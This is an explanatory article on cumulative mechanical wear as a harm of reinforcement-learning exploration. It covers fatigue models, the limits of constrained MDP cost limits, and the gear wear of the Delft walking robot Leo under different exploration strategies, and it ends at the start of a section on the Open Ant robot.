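# Cumulative wear and fatigue as a form of exploration harm

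## Harm during learning, the usual limits on it, and how fatigue adds up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher next time. Researchers have used it to train robots, game-playing programs, recommendation systems and language models. The trials can do damage. A robot trying a new movement may fall over, and a treatment program trying an unfamiliar dose may hurt a patient. Exploration harm is the damage that a learning system does to itself, its users or its surroundings through these trials.

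Exploration can cause harm in a single event, but harm can also build up over thousands of trials, none of which has a noticeable effect by itself. Machine parts wear and crack this way, and a person who has put up with many small annoyances from an online service may leave after one more. The usual safety limits in reinforcement learning apply to a single action or a single attempt at the task, so they may not prevent damage that shows only in the total. Metal fatigue is a good first example because engineers can quantify it.

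### Learning by trial and error

Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, explain the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a robot that learns to return a table tennis ball. At each step the robot observes a state, which includes the positions and speeds of the ball and of its own joints. It then takes an action, for instance a torque (a turning force) at each motor. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward is a number that rates the step, here based on whether the hits succeed and perhaps on how much energy they use. Learning means searching for the policy that collects the largest total reward.

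Most robot tasks run in episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, lasting some number of steps H, after which a person or a mechanism resets the scene and the step count. In pole balancing, for example, someone puts the fallen pole back on the robot's hand, but the gearbox keeps the wear from the failed attempt.

Nobody tells the learner which action would have been correct, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain. A robot must experiment to find a better stroke than its current best, but it also has to use what it finds. The simplest compromise, epsilon-greedy, takes the best action found so far most of the time and a random action with some small probability. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a rule can crash a learning helicopter repeatedly, and that random exploration wastes a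 lot of time in regions where the best policy would never go. For slow damage, this wasted time may matter more than the crashes, since every wasted movement also loads the machine.

### Harm as a single bad event

Writers on safe exploration have mostly focused on crashes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, Amodei and colleagues (2016) warn that badly chosen actions may destroy the agent or trap it in states it cannot leave. Their typical example is a robot helicopter that flies into the ground. Two of the remedies they review, learning from demonstrations and exploring in simulation, would also reduce wear because the real machine makes fewer trials. Other remedies would not, such as letting the learner act freely wherever a trusted backup policy could still rescue it. Under that rule, a dive towards the ground is acceptable as long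 as the vehicle can pull out in time. This is sound protection against a collision, but each pull-out also bends the airframe, which gets weaker over repeated dives.

The mathematical methods that García and Fernández survey make the same assumption. One defines the risk of a policy as the probability that it ends in an error state, with a cost function of 1 if an error state occurs and 0 otherwise. Another calls a transition fatal when its reward falls below a threshold. A movement that uses up a ten-thousandth of a gear's life has a cost of 0 under the first definition and isn't fatal under the second. Other methods let the learner visit only states from which it can return to where it started. An arm that swings hard and comes back to its original joint angles counts as having returned, but no return would be possible if the state also included how much life the arm had left.

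*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method that explicitly allows small harms. A human supervisor blocks catastrophic actions, meaning those so harmful that the agent should never take them, but lets the learner take merely sub-optimal ones because catastrophic actions are orders of magnitude worse. That reasoning holds only for one action at a time. If a catastrophe does a thousand times as much harm as a clumsy movement, a thousand clumsy movements do as much harm as the catastrophe, and learners often need far more trials than that. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) estimates that a standard game-playing agent makes around a million catastrophic mistakes alone, such as jumping off a cliff, during training.

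Robotics researchers knew about wear. Kober and colleagues wrote in 2013 that robot hardware "suffers from wear and tear", that repairs are expensive, laborious and slow, and that safe exploration is therefore a key issue, though the wider field often neglects it. They noted that hitting a table tennis ball very hard may score well but shorten the robot's life, and that wear changes how a robot responds to commands, so learning may never fully settle. They mostly advised learning from few trials and designing the reward carefully, and did not propose counting the wear and stopping at a limit.

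More recent work only partly addresses cumulative wear. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, count a motion as safe if nothing collides and no joint exceeds its limits on position, speed, acceleration, jerk or torque. Before each step, their system simulates the proposed motion followed by an emergency stop, and executes the motion only if the whole sequence is safe. Otherwise, the robot brakes along a path that has already passed the check. This protects the robot from the first trial, which few methods do. However, the robot brakes as quickly as the joint limits permit, so a learner that repeatedly triggers braking jolts its joints each time without exceeding any limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, mention that a factory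 might balance output against machine wear by capping the expected maintenance cost, but their robot examples cover only falls, collisions and torques too high for a robot to survive even once.

### The constrained Markov decision process and three kinds of limit

The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman set out its theory in a 1999 book, and the examples in the description by its publisher, Routledge, are delays, losses and throughput, which are closer to network engineering than to robots. The model adds a second score to the first. Besides the reward r, each action a in state s brings a cost c, and the task is to choose the policy π that solves

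maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where the sums run over the steps t, E stands for the average over the chance events that follow from using π, and d is the limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit.

The expectation (E) in the constraint is a well-known weakness when the harm is a crash. A policy that does no harm in ninety-nine episodes and fifty times the limit in the hundredth averages half the limit, so it passes. With slow damage, the total over thousands of episodes is close to the average multiplied by the number of episodes, so a limit on the average is a useful guide to the total. The problem is that the constraint adds up harm within only one episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing the constraint, some on averages and some requiring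 certainty, and each covers steps 0 to H of a single episode, after which the count resets to zero.

Many versions of the model also discount costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, the cost of step 500 is reduced to less than a hundredth of its size. Discounting makes the mathematics easier, but a late load does the same damage to a gear tooth as an early one.

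Most algorithms for CMDPs subtract λ·c from the reward, where c is the cost and λ is an adjustable weight. They raise λ while the policy breaks the limit and lower it while the policy is below the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues give the update as λ ← λ + α(J − d), where J is the policy's current expected cost, d is the limit and α is a step size. The method therefore relies on violations to find the right λ. Kiemel and Kröger point out that constrained algorithms typically give no strict guarantee, especially at the start of training, when the agent behaves at random. The usual objective also requires only that the final policy respect the limit, and doesn't count the damage done during training.

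Limits on cost come in three kinds, which differ in when the count starts again.

A per-step limit requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step t, with nothing carried over from one step to the next. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a cap on motor torque, where exceeding the cap even once can ruin the hardware, and a cap on each dose of a drug.

A per-episode limit bounds the summed cost of one episode, usually on average over episodes. This is the CMDP constraint above.

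A lifetime budget B limits the total cost of all training and use, and it never resets. Over K episodes, the constraint is Σₖ Σₜ c ≤ B, where c is the cost at each step.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) lists only the first two as the typical ways to constrain an agent in a CMDP. Stricter enforcement does not supply the third. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers limits that must hold with certainty, even during training, which is the strictest requirement in the literature, but its cumulative limit also applies to a single episode. A learner that stays within a per-episode limit d for K episodes may still accumulate a total of K·d. To keep the total within B this way, an engineer would have to set d to B/K, but nobody knows in advance how many episodes K learning will take.

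*Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2023) comes closer to limiting cumulative wear, since it counts costs over the whole learning period of T steps. But it bounds the average cost per step. If the average may be as high as c̄, the total may be as high as c̄·T, so the allowed total grows with the length of training, while a machine part's life is fixed.

A CMDP can treat the machine's whole life as one episode, which makes its constraint a lifetime budget, at least on average. The gap is therefore more in practice than in theory. But a CMDP also assumes the Markov property, which, as Kober and colleagues explain it, requires the present state to contain everything needed to predict what comes next. A new gear and a nearly broken one can sit at the same angle and turn at the same speed. Unless the state includes the accumulated damage, the policy cannot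 distinguish the two gears and will treat them the same way.

### How fatigue adds up

Fatigue is damage from repeated loads, each too small to break the part alone. *Fatigue* (Roylance, 2001), a teaching text from MIT, explains that because a single application of the load does no harm, an engineer relying on an ordinary stress calculation may wrongly conclude that the part is safe. The modern study of fatigue began with August Wöhler, who worked for the German railways in the mid-nineteenth century and wanted to know why axles broke in service under loads they should have withstood. A loaded axle bends slightly, which squeezes the metal on one side and stretches it on the other. Half a turn later the two sides have changed places, so every revolution of the wheel is a complete load cycle, and an axle goes through a great many cycles on a train journey.

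Engineers describe a material's resistance to fatigue by its S–N curve. A tester loads a specimen up and down with a constant amplitude until it breaks, notes the number of cycles, and repeats this at other amplitudes. Over much of the range the results follow a power law, which Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, use in the form

N = a·σ^(−b)

where N is the number of cycles to failure, σ the amplitude of the load (strictly the stress, or force per area) and a and b are constants of the material. The exponent does most of the work. With b = 5, doubling the load divides the life by 2⁵, or 32. How fast the cycles come hardly matters: lecture notes on iMechanica (2014), a site for mechanics researchers, state that the number of cycles to fracture depends on the amplitude of the load and is nearly independent of its frequency. A robot that pauses between trials therefore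 gains nothing for its metal, unless slower movement also means smaller loads.

Real loads vary. Miner's rule handles this by giving each cycle its share of the life and adding the shares up:

D = Σ n/N

Here n is the number of cycles at some amplitude and N the number the part would survive at that amplitude alone. D is the damage fraction, the share of the part's fatigue life already used, and the rule predicts failure at D = 1. (For an irregular load history, a procedure called rainflow counting first sorts the ups and downs into cycles.)

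For example, suppose a single pull at 400 MPa (megapascals) would break a part, so its static strength is 400 MPa. The part survives 1,000,000 cycles at 100 MPa and, with b = 5, 31,250 cycles at 200 MPa. During training, a robot puts it through 20,000 cycles at 200 MPa and 300,000 at 100 MPa. The cycles at 200 MPa use 20,000/31,250 = 0.64 of the part's life and those at 100 MPa use 300,000/1,000,000 = 0.30, so D = 0.94, although no load exceeded half the static strength. The cycles at 200 MPa were about 6% of the total but did about two thirds of the damage. The part has enough life left for 60,000 more cycles at 100 MPa or 1,875 at 200 MPa.

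A per-step limit set anywhere between 200 and 400 MPa would have allowed every one of these loads. If the cycles were spread evenly over 1,000 episodes, each episode would have added 0.00094 to D, and a seemingly cautious per-episode limit of 0.001 would have allowed them all. It would also have allowed the next sixty-odd episodes, by which time the rule predicts a broken part, so only a running total of D would reveal the problem.

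However, in some materials, including steel, the S–N curve flattens out at an endurance limit, a stress below which a part does not fail however many times it is loaded. Setting the per-step limit at that level, rather than near the static strength, would prevent fatigue without the need to count loads, and designers of steel parts do work this way. But it would also rule out every harder movement, including the few a robot might need to learn something. Aluminium, which is common in light machines, has no endurance limit, so designers of aluminium parts must plan a lifetime and stay within it.

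### Where Miner's rule errs

Miner's rule rests on the central assumption that damage accumulates at a steady rate. Roylance calls the rule a useful approximation but advises scepticism about that assumption. As some regions of the metal stop carrying load, the rest must carry more, and damage speeds up towards the end. Other processes, such as crack-tip blunting, can slow the damage.

The order of the loads also affects when a part fails, although Miner's rule predicts the same life for any order. eFatigue, an engineering site for fatigue calculations, reports that parts tested with typical load histories usually fail at a damage sum D between 0.3 and 1.0. Parts fail at a D below 1 when high loads come before low ones, and above 1 when the order is reversed. *Investigation of Fatigue Damage to Welded Joints under Variable Amplitude Loading Spectra* (2009) confirmed in tests that D at failure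 depended strongly on the load sequence. For random loads, eFatigue gives a D near 1, but some test programmes have found lives ten times shorter than predicted.

This is a particular problem for learning machines, because a robot that starts out clumsy and grows smoother bears its high loads first and its low loads later, the order in which the rule overestimates a part's life. If the part in the example went through its 20,000 hard cycles first, it had reached D = 0.64 before the gentle phase began, which is already within the range where real parts have failed.

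Fatigue life also varies between seemingly identical specimens, which can differ by orders of magnitude under the same load. Roylance says it takes perhaps twenty specimens at each of about ten load levels to fix an S–N curve with statistical confidence. At the usual top speed of ten cycles a second, a test of ten million cycles lasts 11.6 days. An engineer who has only one robot and takes the curve from a handbook knows little about how long a particular part will last beyond the typical life for parts of that kind. A sensible budget would therefore stop well short of D = 1.

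This gradual damage can be invisible from outside. Lecture notes from MIT divide fatigue life into the cycles needed to start a crack and the cycles needed to grow it to final fracture. The crack usually starts at a small flaw, where stress concentrates and thin layers of metal slide back and forth until they form a notch. It then grows with each cycle at a rate given by the Paris law, da/dN = A·ΔK^m, where a is the crack length (half-length for a crack in the middle of a plate), A and m are material constants, and ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack tip swings in each cycle. Since ΔK rises with the square root of the crack's length, longer cracks grow faster. For steel, with m = 3, a crack four times as long grows eight times as fast.

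In one of Roylance's exercises, a crack in a steel part grows from a half-length of 0.1 mm to 2.5 mm, at which point the remaining metal can no longer hold and the crack runs through it at once. Under the crack-growth law, half the cycles pass before the half-length reaches 0.28 mm, and about half of all the growth happens in the last tenth of the cycles. Course slides from TU Delft's *Shake, rattle and roll* (2011) describe this process as damage that accumulates "with little sign that anything is happening", followed by sudden failure. A log of the robot's training would contain thousands of uneventful episodes and one breakdown, so a reader could easily blame the last movement.

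### Three properties of cumulative harm

Trials can wear out things other than metal, and other cumulative harms may not behave the same way. Much depends on whether the harm adds up linearly, whether the thing harmed recovers, and whether anyone can measure the harm as it grows.

If harm adds up linearly, each action does the same harm regardless of what came before it, and a simple sum gives the correct total. If it does not, the same action may do little harm early on and severe harm later, and a harm budget based on a simple sum will misjudge both. Fatigue adds up linearly to a first approximation, with the errors just described.

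A per-episode limit works well when a system recovers fully between episodes, as a motor does if it cools down completely before the next one. Fatigue cracks do not close when a machine is idle, so the damage total must carry over from one episode to the next. When recovery is partial, only part of the total carries over, and safety depends partly on how long the system rests between trials.

A controller can enforce a temperature limit by measuring the motor's temperature and stopping when it gets too high. Fatigue is much harder to measure. Aircraft inspectors can look for cracks and replace a part before a crack reaches the critical length, but in the first phase of fatigue life there is no crack to find. Wu and colleagues note that sensors can measure the forces on a tool, but its remaining lifespan has to be estimated. A robot's fatigue budget relies on that kind of estimate, so any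 error in the S–N curve or in Miner's rule makes the budget inaccurate.

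## The walking robot Leo, whose gears lasted five minutes of learning

Leo is a two-legged robot, about 50 cm tall, that engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands built to learn walking by trial and error. Its gears wore out so fast that they became a research subject themselves. *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots* (Schuitema, 2012) describes the robot and its breakdowns, and *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013) estimates how much of a gear's life each movement uses. *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) simulates nine ways of exploring and counts the worn-out gears and falls for each. Its results help to answer whether limiting single actions can also limit damage that builds up over thousands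 of them.

### Eight hours of walking, five minutes of learning

Schuitema wanted a robot that could walk for days and withstand frequent falls. He kept Leo small, because the force of a fall grows steeply with height, and put foam on the torso and between the hips. An arm lets the robot stand up by itself. A boom keeps it from tipping sideways, supplies power and makes it walk in circles.

He first tested the hardware with a preprogrammed controller. Leo walked for about eight hours, took more than 43,000 steps and fell 30 times, mostly on purpose so that its motors could cool while it lay on the floor. Leo was still walking when a software bug ended the test, but inspection revealed severe damage to its hip gearboxes.

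An early version of the robot broke after five minutes of learning to walk. The hip gearboxes were the weakest part, and elsewhere Schuitema says they typically lasted five to ten minutes during learning. He fitted elastic couplings between the motors and the legs to reduce the impacts, and softer couplings in the hips raised the time between failures to about 30 minutes. But the couplings also made learning harder, because they let a leg move slightly relative to its motor. No sensor measured that movement, so the observed state no longer contained everything needed to predict the next one.

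The longest learning run on the real robot took four and a half hours. For the first five minutes, the preprogrammed controller made Leo walk while the learner recorded how well each action worked. The robot still broke every half hour on average, or about nine times in all, and the cost of parts and repairs kept Schuitema from repeating the experiment. The easier start may explain some of the improvement from five minutes to thirty. Meijdam uses the half-hour figure for a robot refining a gait it already has and the five-minute figure for one learning from scratch.

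In Schuitema's simulations, learning from scratch took three to six hours, depending on control delays and how uneven the floor was, and the robot fell roughly 5,000 times. At five minutes per gearbox, the real robot would have gone through 36 to 72 gearboxes.

Heat also weakened Leo's motors, but unlike the gear damage, this effect went away with rest. After half an hour of walking, the motors reached about 75 °C and delivered less torque, and the robot fell after about five steps instead of fifty or more. Once the motors had cooled, Leo walked as well as before.

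### How a change of direction damages a gear

Gear teeth have some play between them, called backlash. In Leo's motors it is about 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. The teeth stay in contact as long as the motor pushes in one direction. When the torque changes sign, they separate, the motor speeds up freely across the gap, and the teeth collide on the other side. Engineers call this a re-engagement.

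Meijdam suspected these blows because of the contrast between eight hours and five minutes. Apart from the falls, which the foam softened, the main difference he saw between the two controllers was how often the torque reversed. An untrained learner changes the voltage on its motors almost at random, thirty times a second. He calculated the peak torque on the gear as

T_max = T + √(T² + 2·T·θ·k)

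where T is the torque of the motor, θ the backlash and k the stiffness of the coupling between motor and leg. Without any backlash the peak would be 2T, because a load that arrives suddenly stretches a spring twice as far as one that arrives slowly. The gap adds to this, since the motor gathers speed while it crosses.

With the values for Leo's hip, the motor torque at full voltage is about 2.5 newton-metres and the blow is about 5.8. At a third of full voltage, they are 0.8 and 2.4. The stress in a tooth is proportional to the torque, and in the S–N curve that Meijdam used, the number of cycles to failure falls with roughly the 3.8th power of the stress. One reversal at full voltage therefore uses up about thirty times as much of the gear's life as one at a third of full voltage. A learner can make its gears last longer by reversing less often or at a lower voltage.

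The damage measure J adds up these blows:

J = Σ 1/(45·N_k)

Here N_k is the number of cycles a tooth would survive at the stress of re-engagement k, and 45 is the number of teeth on the last gear in the gearbox, the one that usually fails. Meijdam assumed that the impacts are spread equally over all the teeth. The formula is Miner's rule applied to a gear, so the gear should fail when J reaches 1.

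Koryakovskiy and colleagues let the sum, J, continue past 1, as if someone replaced the gear each time it broke. The value of J at the end of learning is then the number of gears used up. They preferred this measure to the time until the first failure because wear slowed after about 25 minutes in their simulations, and a figure from the first few minutes would overstate the total.

J covers only the moments when the torque changes sign, so it excludes falls and the shock of a foot hitting the floor. The researchers counted falls separately but did not measure foot impacts as damage.

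### Ways to choose the next action

Koryakovskiy and colleagues worked only in simulation, because experiments on the real Leo would have kept damaging it. They ran each method 50 times, for around 30,000 simulated seconds (a little over eight hours). The learner controlled three motors, at the two hips and the knee of the swinging leg. Thirty times a second, it chose one of seven evenly spaced voltages between −10.7 and +10.7 volts for each motor. The reward favoured walking forward quickly without wasting energy.

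All nine methods learned with the same algorithm, SARSA, whose name lists what it uses at each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. SARSA keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Each update moves the old estimate towards a slightly better-informed guess, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state and action, and α sets how far it moves. The methods differed only in how they picked the action.

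The greedy method always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Epsilon-greedy (ε-greedy) does the same, except that in 5% of steps it takes a random action. Both ignore what the motor was doing a moment earlier, so the voltage can jump from full forward to full backward in one step.

Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise (OU) makes exploration smoother in time. The learner takes the best-looking action and adds a disturbance n, which it updates at every step by

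n ← n + θ(μ − n) + σ·g

where g is a fresh random number, σ sets the size of the random kicks, and θ (no longer the backlash) sets how strongly the disturbance returns to its mean μ, here zero. Each value stays close to the one before. With the study's setting of θ = 0.001, a disturbance takes about a thousand steps, or 33 seconds, to fade, so it can push a leg the same way for many footsteps.

In Meijdam's method, PADA ("previous action-dependent action"), the learner may only keep the present voltage level or move one level up or down at each step. This limit applies both to the actions it rates best and to its random ones. Going from full forward to full backward therefore takes six steps, or a fifth of a second. PADA-2 allows two levels per step, which halves that time. ε-PADA restricts only the random actions. OU-PADA picks the best action within one level of the last and then adds OU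 noise.

Limiting how much an action can differ from the previous one creates a problem for the learner, because the actions it may take next depend on its last action, which the state does not include. Meijdam tried adding the last torque to the state on a simulated pendulum, but this slowed learning because there were more states to learn about. PADA needs no extra variable. SARSA already stores a value for each state-action pair, and the action in the pair determines which actions may follow, so the stored values can account for the restriction.

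### Fewer broken gears

The table gives averages over the 50 runs with 95% confidence intervals. It leaves out two of the researchers' hybrid methods, which did roughly as well as ε-PADA.

| Method | Gears used up (J) | Minutes to first failure | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.7 ± 34.0 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 1,984 ± 241 | 1,908 ± 193 |
| ε-greedy | 79.1 ± 21.2 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 3,529 ± 351 | 2,109 ± 122 |
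| ε-PADA | 55.5 ± 22.1 | 4.4 ± 0.6 | 2,478 ± 294 | 2,193 ± 129 |
| PADA-2 | 4.92 ± 1.00 | 73 ± 36 | 2,962 ± 206 | 1,930 ± 150 |
| PADA | 1.86 ± 1.11 | 339 ± 251 | 5,099 ± 399 | 1,824 ± 180 |
| OU | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 5.2 ± 0.5 | 15,919 ± 144 | 3,501 ± 110 |
| OU-PADA | 2.94 ± 2.73 | 378 ± 296 | 12,435 ± 227 | 2,811 ± 174 |

The return is the total reward, without discounting, that the robot collects with what it has learned, so a higher return means better walking.

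Limiting the change of voltage cut gear wear about fortyfold, from 79 gears under ε-greedy to fewer than two under PADA. The intervals are wide. Their outer ends would allow a reduction of only twentyfold or one of more than a hundredfold, and they are too wide to rank PADA against OU-PADA. The difference between the limited and unlimited methods is beyond doubt, though. (In one sentence Koryakovskiy and colleagues write that choosing actions near the previous one "dramatically reduces" the mean time before failure. Their own table has it rising from 4.4 minutes to 339, so the sentence must be a slip.)

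Although no single step reveals the damage, PADA slowed it by limiting how much the action can change from one step to the next. Abrupt changes make the gear teeth collide. A motor that can move only one level at a time reverses less often, and when it reverses, it must pass through the low voltages, where a blow does about a thirtieth as much damage. A cap on voltage would have done nothing, since every level was within the motor's range. An engineer could choose PADA's limit only after working out how the gears fail.

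Deliberately random actions were not the main cause of wear. The greedy method takes none, yet it still used up 69 gears. ε-PADA restricted only the random actions, which gave the gears almost no protection, and its first gear failed after 4.4 minutes, just as under ε-greedy. This is because the robot's ranking of the actions is close to arbitrary before it has learned anything. Meijdam adds that the starting estimates are optimistic, so whatever the robot tries turns out worse than expected, and another action looks best at the next step. The voltage therefore jumps about even if the robot always takes the action it ranks highest.

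The damage continued after learning ended. Koryakovskiy and colleagues calculated how long a gear would last under the finished gait, with all exploration switched off. It would last about 12 minutes after ε-greedy learning and 699 minutes after PADA. A robot trained the usual way would have kept breaking gears in ordinary use because its reward did not penalize reversals. In Schuitema's version of the walking task, which the later simulations followed closely, the robot lost 3 points for each joule of energy and 125 for each fall, but none for damaging its gears.

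### More falls

Under PADA, however, the robot fell 5,099 times, 44% more often than under ε-greedy, and ended up with the lowest return of all. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a stumbling robot must sometimes reverse a motor at once to avoid falling, which PADA forbids. A full reversal takes a fifth of a second under PADA, a long time for a robot with such short legs. The PADA-2 results support this explanation, since allowing two levels of change per step reduced the falls to 2,962, though it also raised the wear from 1.9 gears to 4.9.

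Compared with ε-greedy, PADA saved about 77 gears but added about 1,570 falls, or roughly twenty falls for each gear saved. PADA is the better choice if twenty falls do less damage than one worn-out gear. The researchers recommend PADA, PADA-2 and OU-PADA for robots like Leo that can survive falls but have weak gears. For robots that suffer serious damage when they fall, they recommend greedy selection or one of the hybrids that restrain only the exploratory actions.

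But less gear wear didn't always mean more falls. PADA-2 had a sixteenth of the gear wear of ε-greedy and 16% fewer falls, and its return was slightly lower but within the margin of error. Adding the limit to OU also reduced both harms, but the return fell by a fifth. Koryakovskiy and colleagues are right that no method was best on both counts, since the greedy method had the fewest falls and PADA the least wear. Their numbers support a narrower claim than a general conflict between gears and balance. A moderate limit on change reduced both wear and falls, while tightening it further reduced wear slightly more but led to many more falls.

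OU produced by far the best walking but also by far the most falls, almost 16,000, probably in part because its disturbances last long enough to tip the robot over. The researchers had chosen its settings for the highest return, so gentler settings might have caused fewer falls. OU-PADA led to more than 12,000 falls, although the article's text at one point lists it among the methods with the fewest.

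When Meijdam first tried PADA on a simulated Leo four years earlier, the predicted time to failure rose from 362 seconds to about 39,000, a factor of 108, and the fall rates did not differ significantly. But he had only 15 runs per method, and he lifted the restriction on actions after about two hours so that the robot could finish learning with its full range. He calculated the factor of 108 from the first 1,200 actions, or 40 seconds of walking, so it describes the roughest part of learning and not the unrestricted part at the end.

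### Which limits would have noticed

A per-episode limit would not have prevented the cumulative wear. In Schuitema's set-up, an episode ended with a fall or after 25 seconds. Even at the early rate of one gear every 4.4 minutes, a full 25-second episode would use less than a tenth of a gear's life, and the average episode under ε-greedy used about 2% at most. A learner could have obeyed a limit of a tenth of a gear per episode and still worn out 79 gears.

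PADA's per-step limit slowed the wear but did not cap the total. The average run still used 1.86 gears, so a robot with one set of gears would probably have broken down before the end. A lifetime budget of J = 1 would have stopped it in time, after five and a half hours on average. The same budget would have stopped an ε-greedy learner after 4.4 minutes, hours before it could walk. A budget alone would therefore have protected the gear but stopped the experiment too early to be useful, so Leo also needed gentle exploration to make any such budget workable.

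Schuitema had already proposed counting harm over the whole of learning. Researchers usually plot a robot's performance against learning time, but he argued that for real robots they should also plot it against "cumulative risk exposure", the total risk the robot has run so far, because repairs may cost more than time. He tested the idea on a very simple simulated walker by splitting the learner in two. One part learned quickly and coarsely which situations lead to large penalties, and the other learned the details of walking more slowly. After any given number of falls, this walker had covered more ground than one trained with ordinary SARSA. However, he used the count only to compare algorithms, and a high count did not change how the robot behaved. The count also included only falls, all weighted equally, so it left out the real robot's repeated gear failures.

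### How far to trust the gear counts

The figure of 79 gears has never been checked on a robot, and the closest physical test gives reason to doubt it. Meijdam mounted a weight on one of Leo's motors to imitate the inertia of a leg and applied a new random voltage every twentieth of a second. His formula predicted failure after 298 seconds, and a simpler version, which he used from then on, predicted 99. Three gearboxes lasted 11,220, 11,940 and 13,380 seconds, more than three hours each and about 40 times as long as the 298-second prediction.

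The error probably comes from the stress calculation. With Meijdam's values, a reversal at Leo's full voltage would put around 2,000 megapascals on a tooth, more than three times what the aluminium alloy he assumed can bear even once. He had to guess the alloy, choosing 7075-T6, a common strong one, and he left out friction. During the tests, the motor ran 20 °C hotter on the random signal than on a smoother one, though his model implied nearly equal power use. He took this as a sign that the model was too simple. The assumption that all 45 teeth share the load would instead make the predicted life too long, because a hip swings through only a fraction of a full turn and a few teeth must take most of the impacts.

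These errors distort the counts more than the comparison between methods. If every stress is too high by the same factor, every J is also too high by a common factor, and the ratio between ε-greedy and PADA stays the same. An error in the exponent of the S–N curve would change the ratio, because PADA's reversals are gentler as well as fewer.

Meijdam also ran two gearboxes on a signal that could change by only one level at a time. He stopped both tests after about 17 hours, before either gearbox broke. On real hardware, limiting the change made gears last at least five times as long. This confirms the direction of the effect, but Meijdam tested only five gearboxes, and the predicted factor of forty is still unconfirmed.

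The tests also cast doubt on the explanation for the five minutes. The gearboxes on the test bench survived for hours under harsher conditions, with a higher voltage and a stiffer coupling than in Leo's hip. Meijdam concluded that random motions contributed little to the early failures, and he suspected falls and footsteps. If he is right, it is a coincidence that the first gear in the simulations of Koryakovskiy and colleagues failed after 4.4 minutes under ε-greedy, close to the real robot's five. The reversals of a whole ε-greedy run might then use up two gears or fewer instead of 79, and the extra falls under PADA would matter much more compared with the gears it saves.

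Falls can't be the whole explanation either. Before Leo learned to walk, Schuitema had it learn to put one foot on a step, with the rest of its body fixed so that it could not fall. The hip gearbox still broke a few times in a series of runs, most of them about 15 minutes long. But the foot struck the step in those runs, so they don't separate the effects of impacts from those of reversals. Only a test of a real Leo learning with and without PADA would settle how much each contributes. Meijdam wanted to run that test but considered the hardware too delicate.

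Even a successful test would apply mainly to robots with similar gears. Leo's critical gear is aluminium, and Koryakovskiy and colleagues expect hardened steel to withstand re-engagements much better. For a robot that has steel gears and is not damaged by falls, they would choose OU, with or without the limit, because it produces the best walking. However, OU probably made the simulated Leo's steps hit the floor harder, which J does not measure. After learning with OU, the robot lifted its legs high and swung them at 0.87 metres per second just before the foot landed, compared with 0.66 after ε-greedy.

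## Robots that learn on their own hardware

Leo was too delicate for the test that would have shown how much its random motions damaged its gears. Several groups have since built robots meant to survive learning. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes one for researchers who normally work in simulation, and records what wore out and broke while it learned to walk. The robot is a real, one-third-size version of the Ant, a simulated four-legged creature that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. It weighs 1.2 kg and has eight motors, one at each hip and knee.

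### Twenty hours of learning to walk

The Open Ant walks back and forth across a circle with a radius of 30 cm. Its reward at each step is the distance it has moved in the current direction, with no penalty for hard movements. That direction reverses once the robot has left the circle. Nobody has to carry the robot back to a starting point, so the task has no episodes, and a per-episode limit would work only if someone divided the run into segments.

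Lupu and colleagues tried two algorithms. SARSA(λ), a variant of the algorithm in Leo's simulations, picks one of eight ready-made leg movements every half second. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trains neural networks and sends new target angles to all the joints about eight times a second. Each algorithm ran for five trials of 80 minutes, and SAC ran for five more on a cheaper version of the robot with plastic gears. In every trial, the robot learned to walk in roughly an hour. Under SARSA(λ), it walked slowly, at 2 to 4 cm per second. About a quarter of the movements SARSA(λ) picked were random, five times the share in Leo's simulations. However, each one swept the legs smoothly for half a second, whereas Leo's learner could reverse a motor thirty times a second.

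Walking gradually wore holes in the feet. Leg housings cracked from accumulated stress, a hip cover fractured, and the plastic gears in the cheaper motors wore down. Vibration occasionally made the power plug lose contact briefly, which interrupted communication with the motors. The team fixed this by wiring the supply directly to the control board. In one trial a leg broke, and the team repaired it within ten minutes and continued. The caption to the article's learning curves places the break in a SARSA(λ) run, but the caption to a photograph of the leg places it in a SAC run. A missing screw may have overloaded the leg, so the break is weak evidence against either algorithm.

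One broken leg in 15 trials, or 20 hours, is a great improvement on Leo, whose hip gearboxes lasted 5 to 30 minutes. But most of the damage happened earlier, during development, and the list of failures doesn't include running times. An engineer therefore couldn't use it to work out how many hours a foot or a housing lasts, which is necessary for a lifetime budget.

### Hardware that tolerates wear

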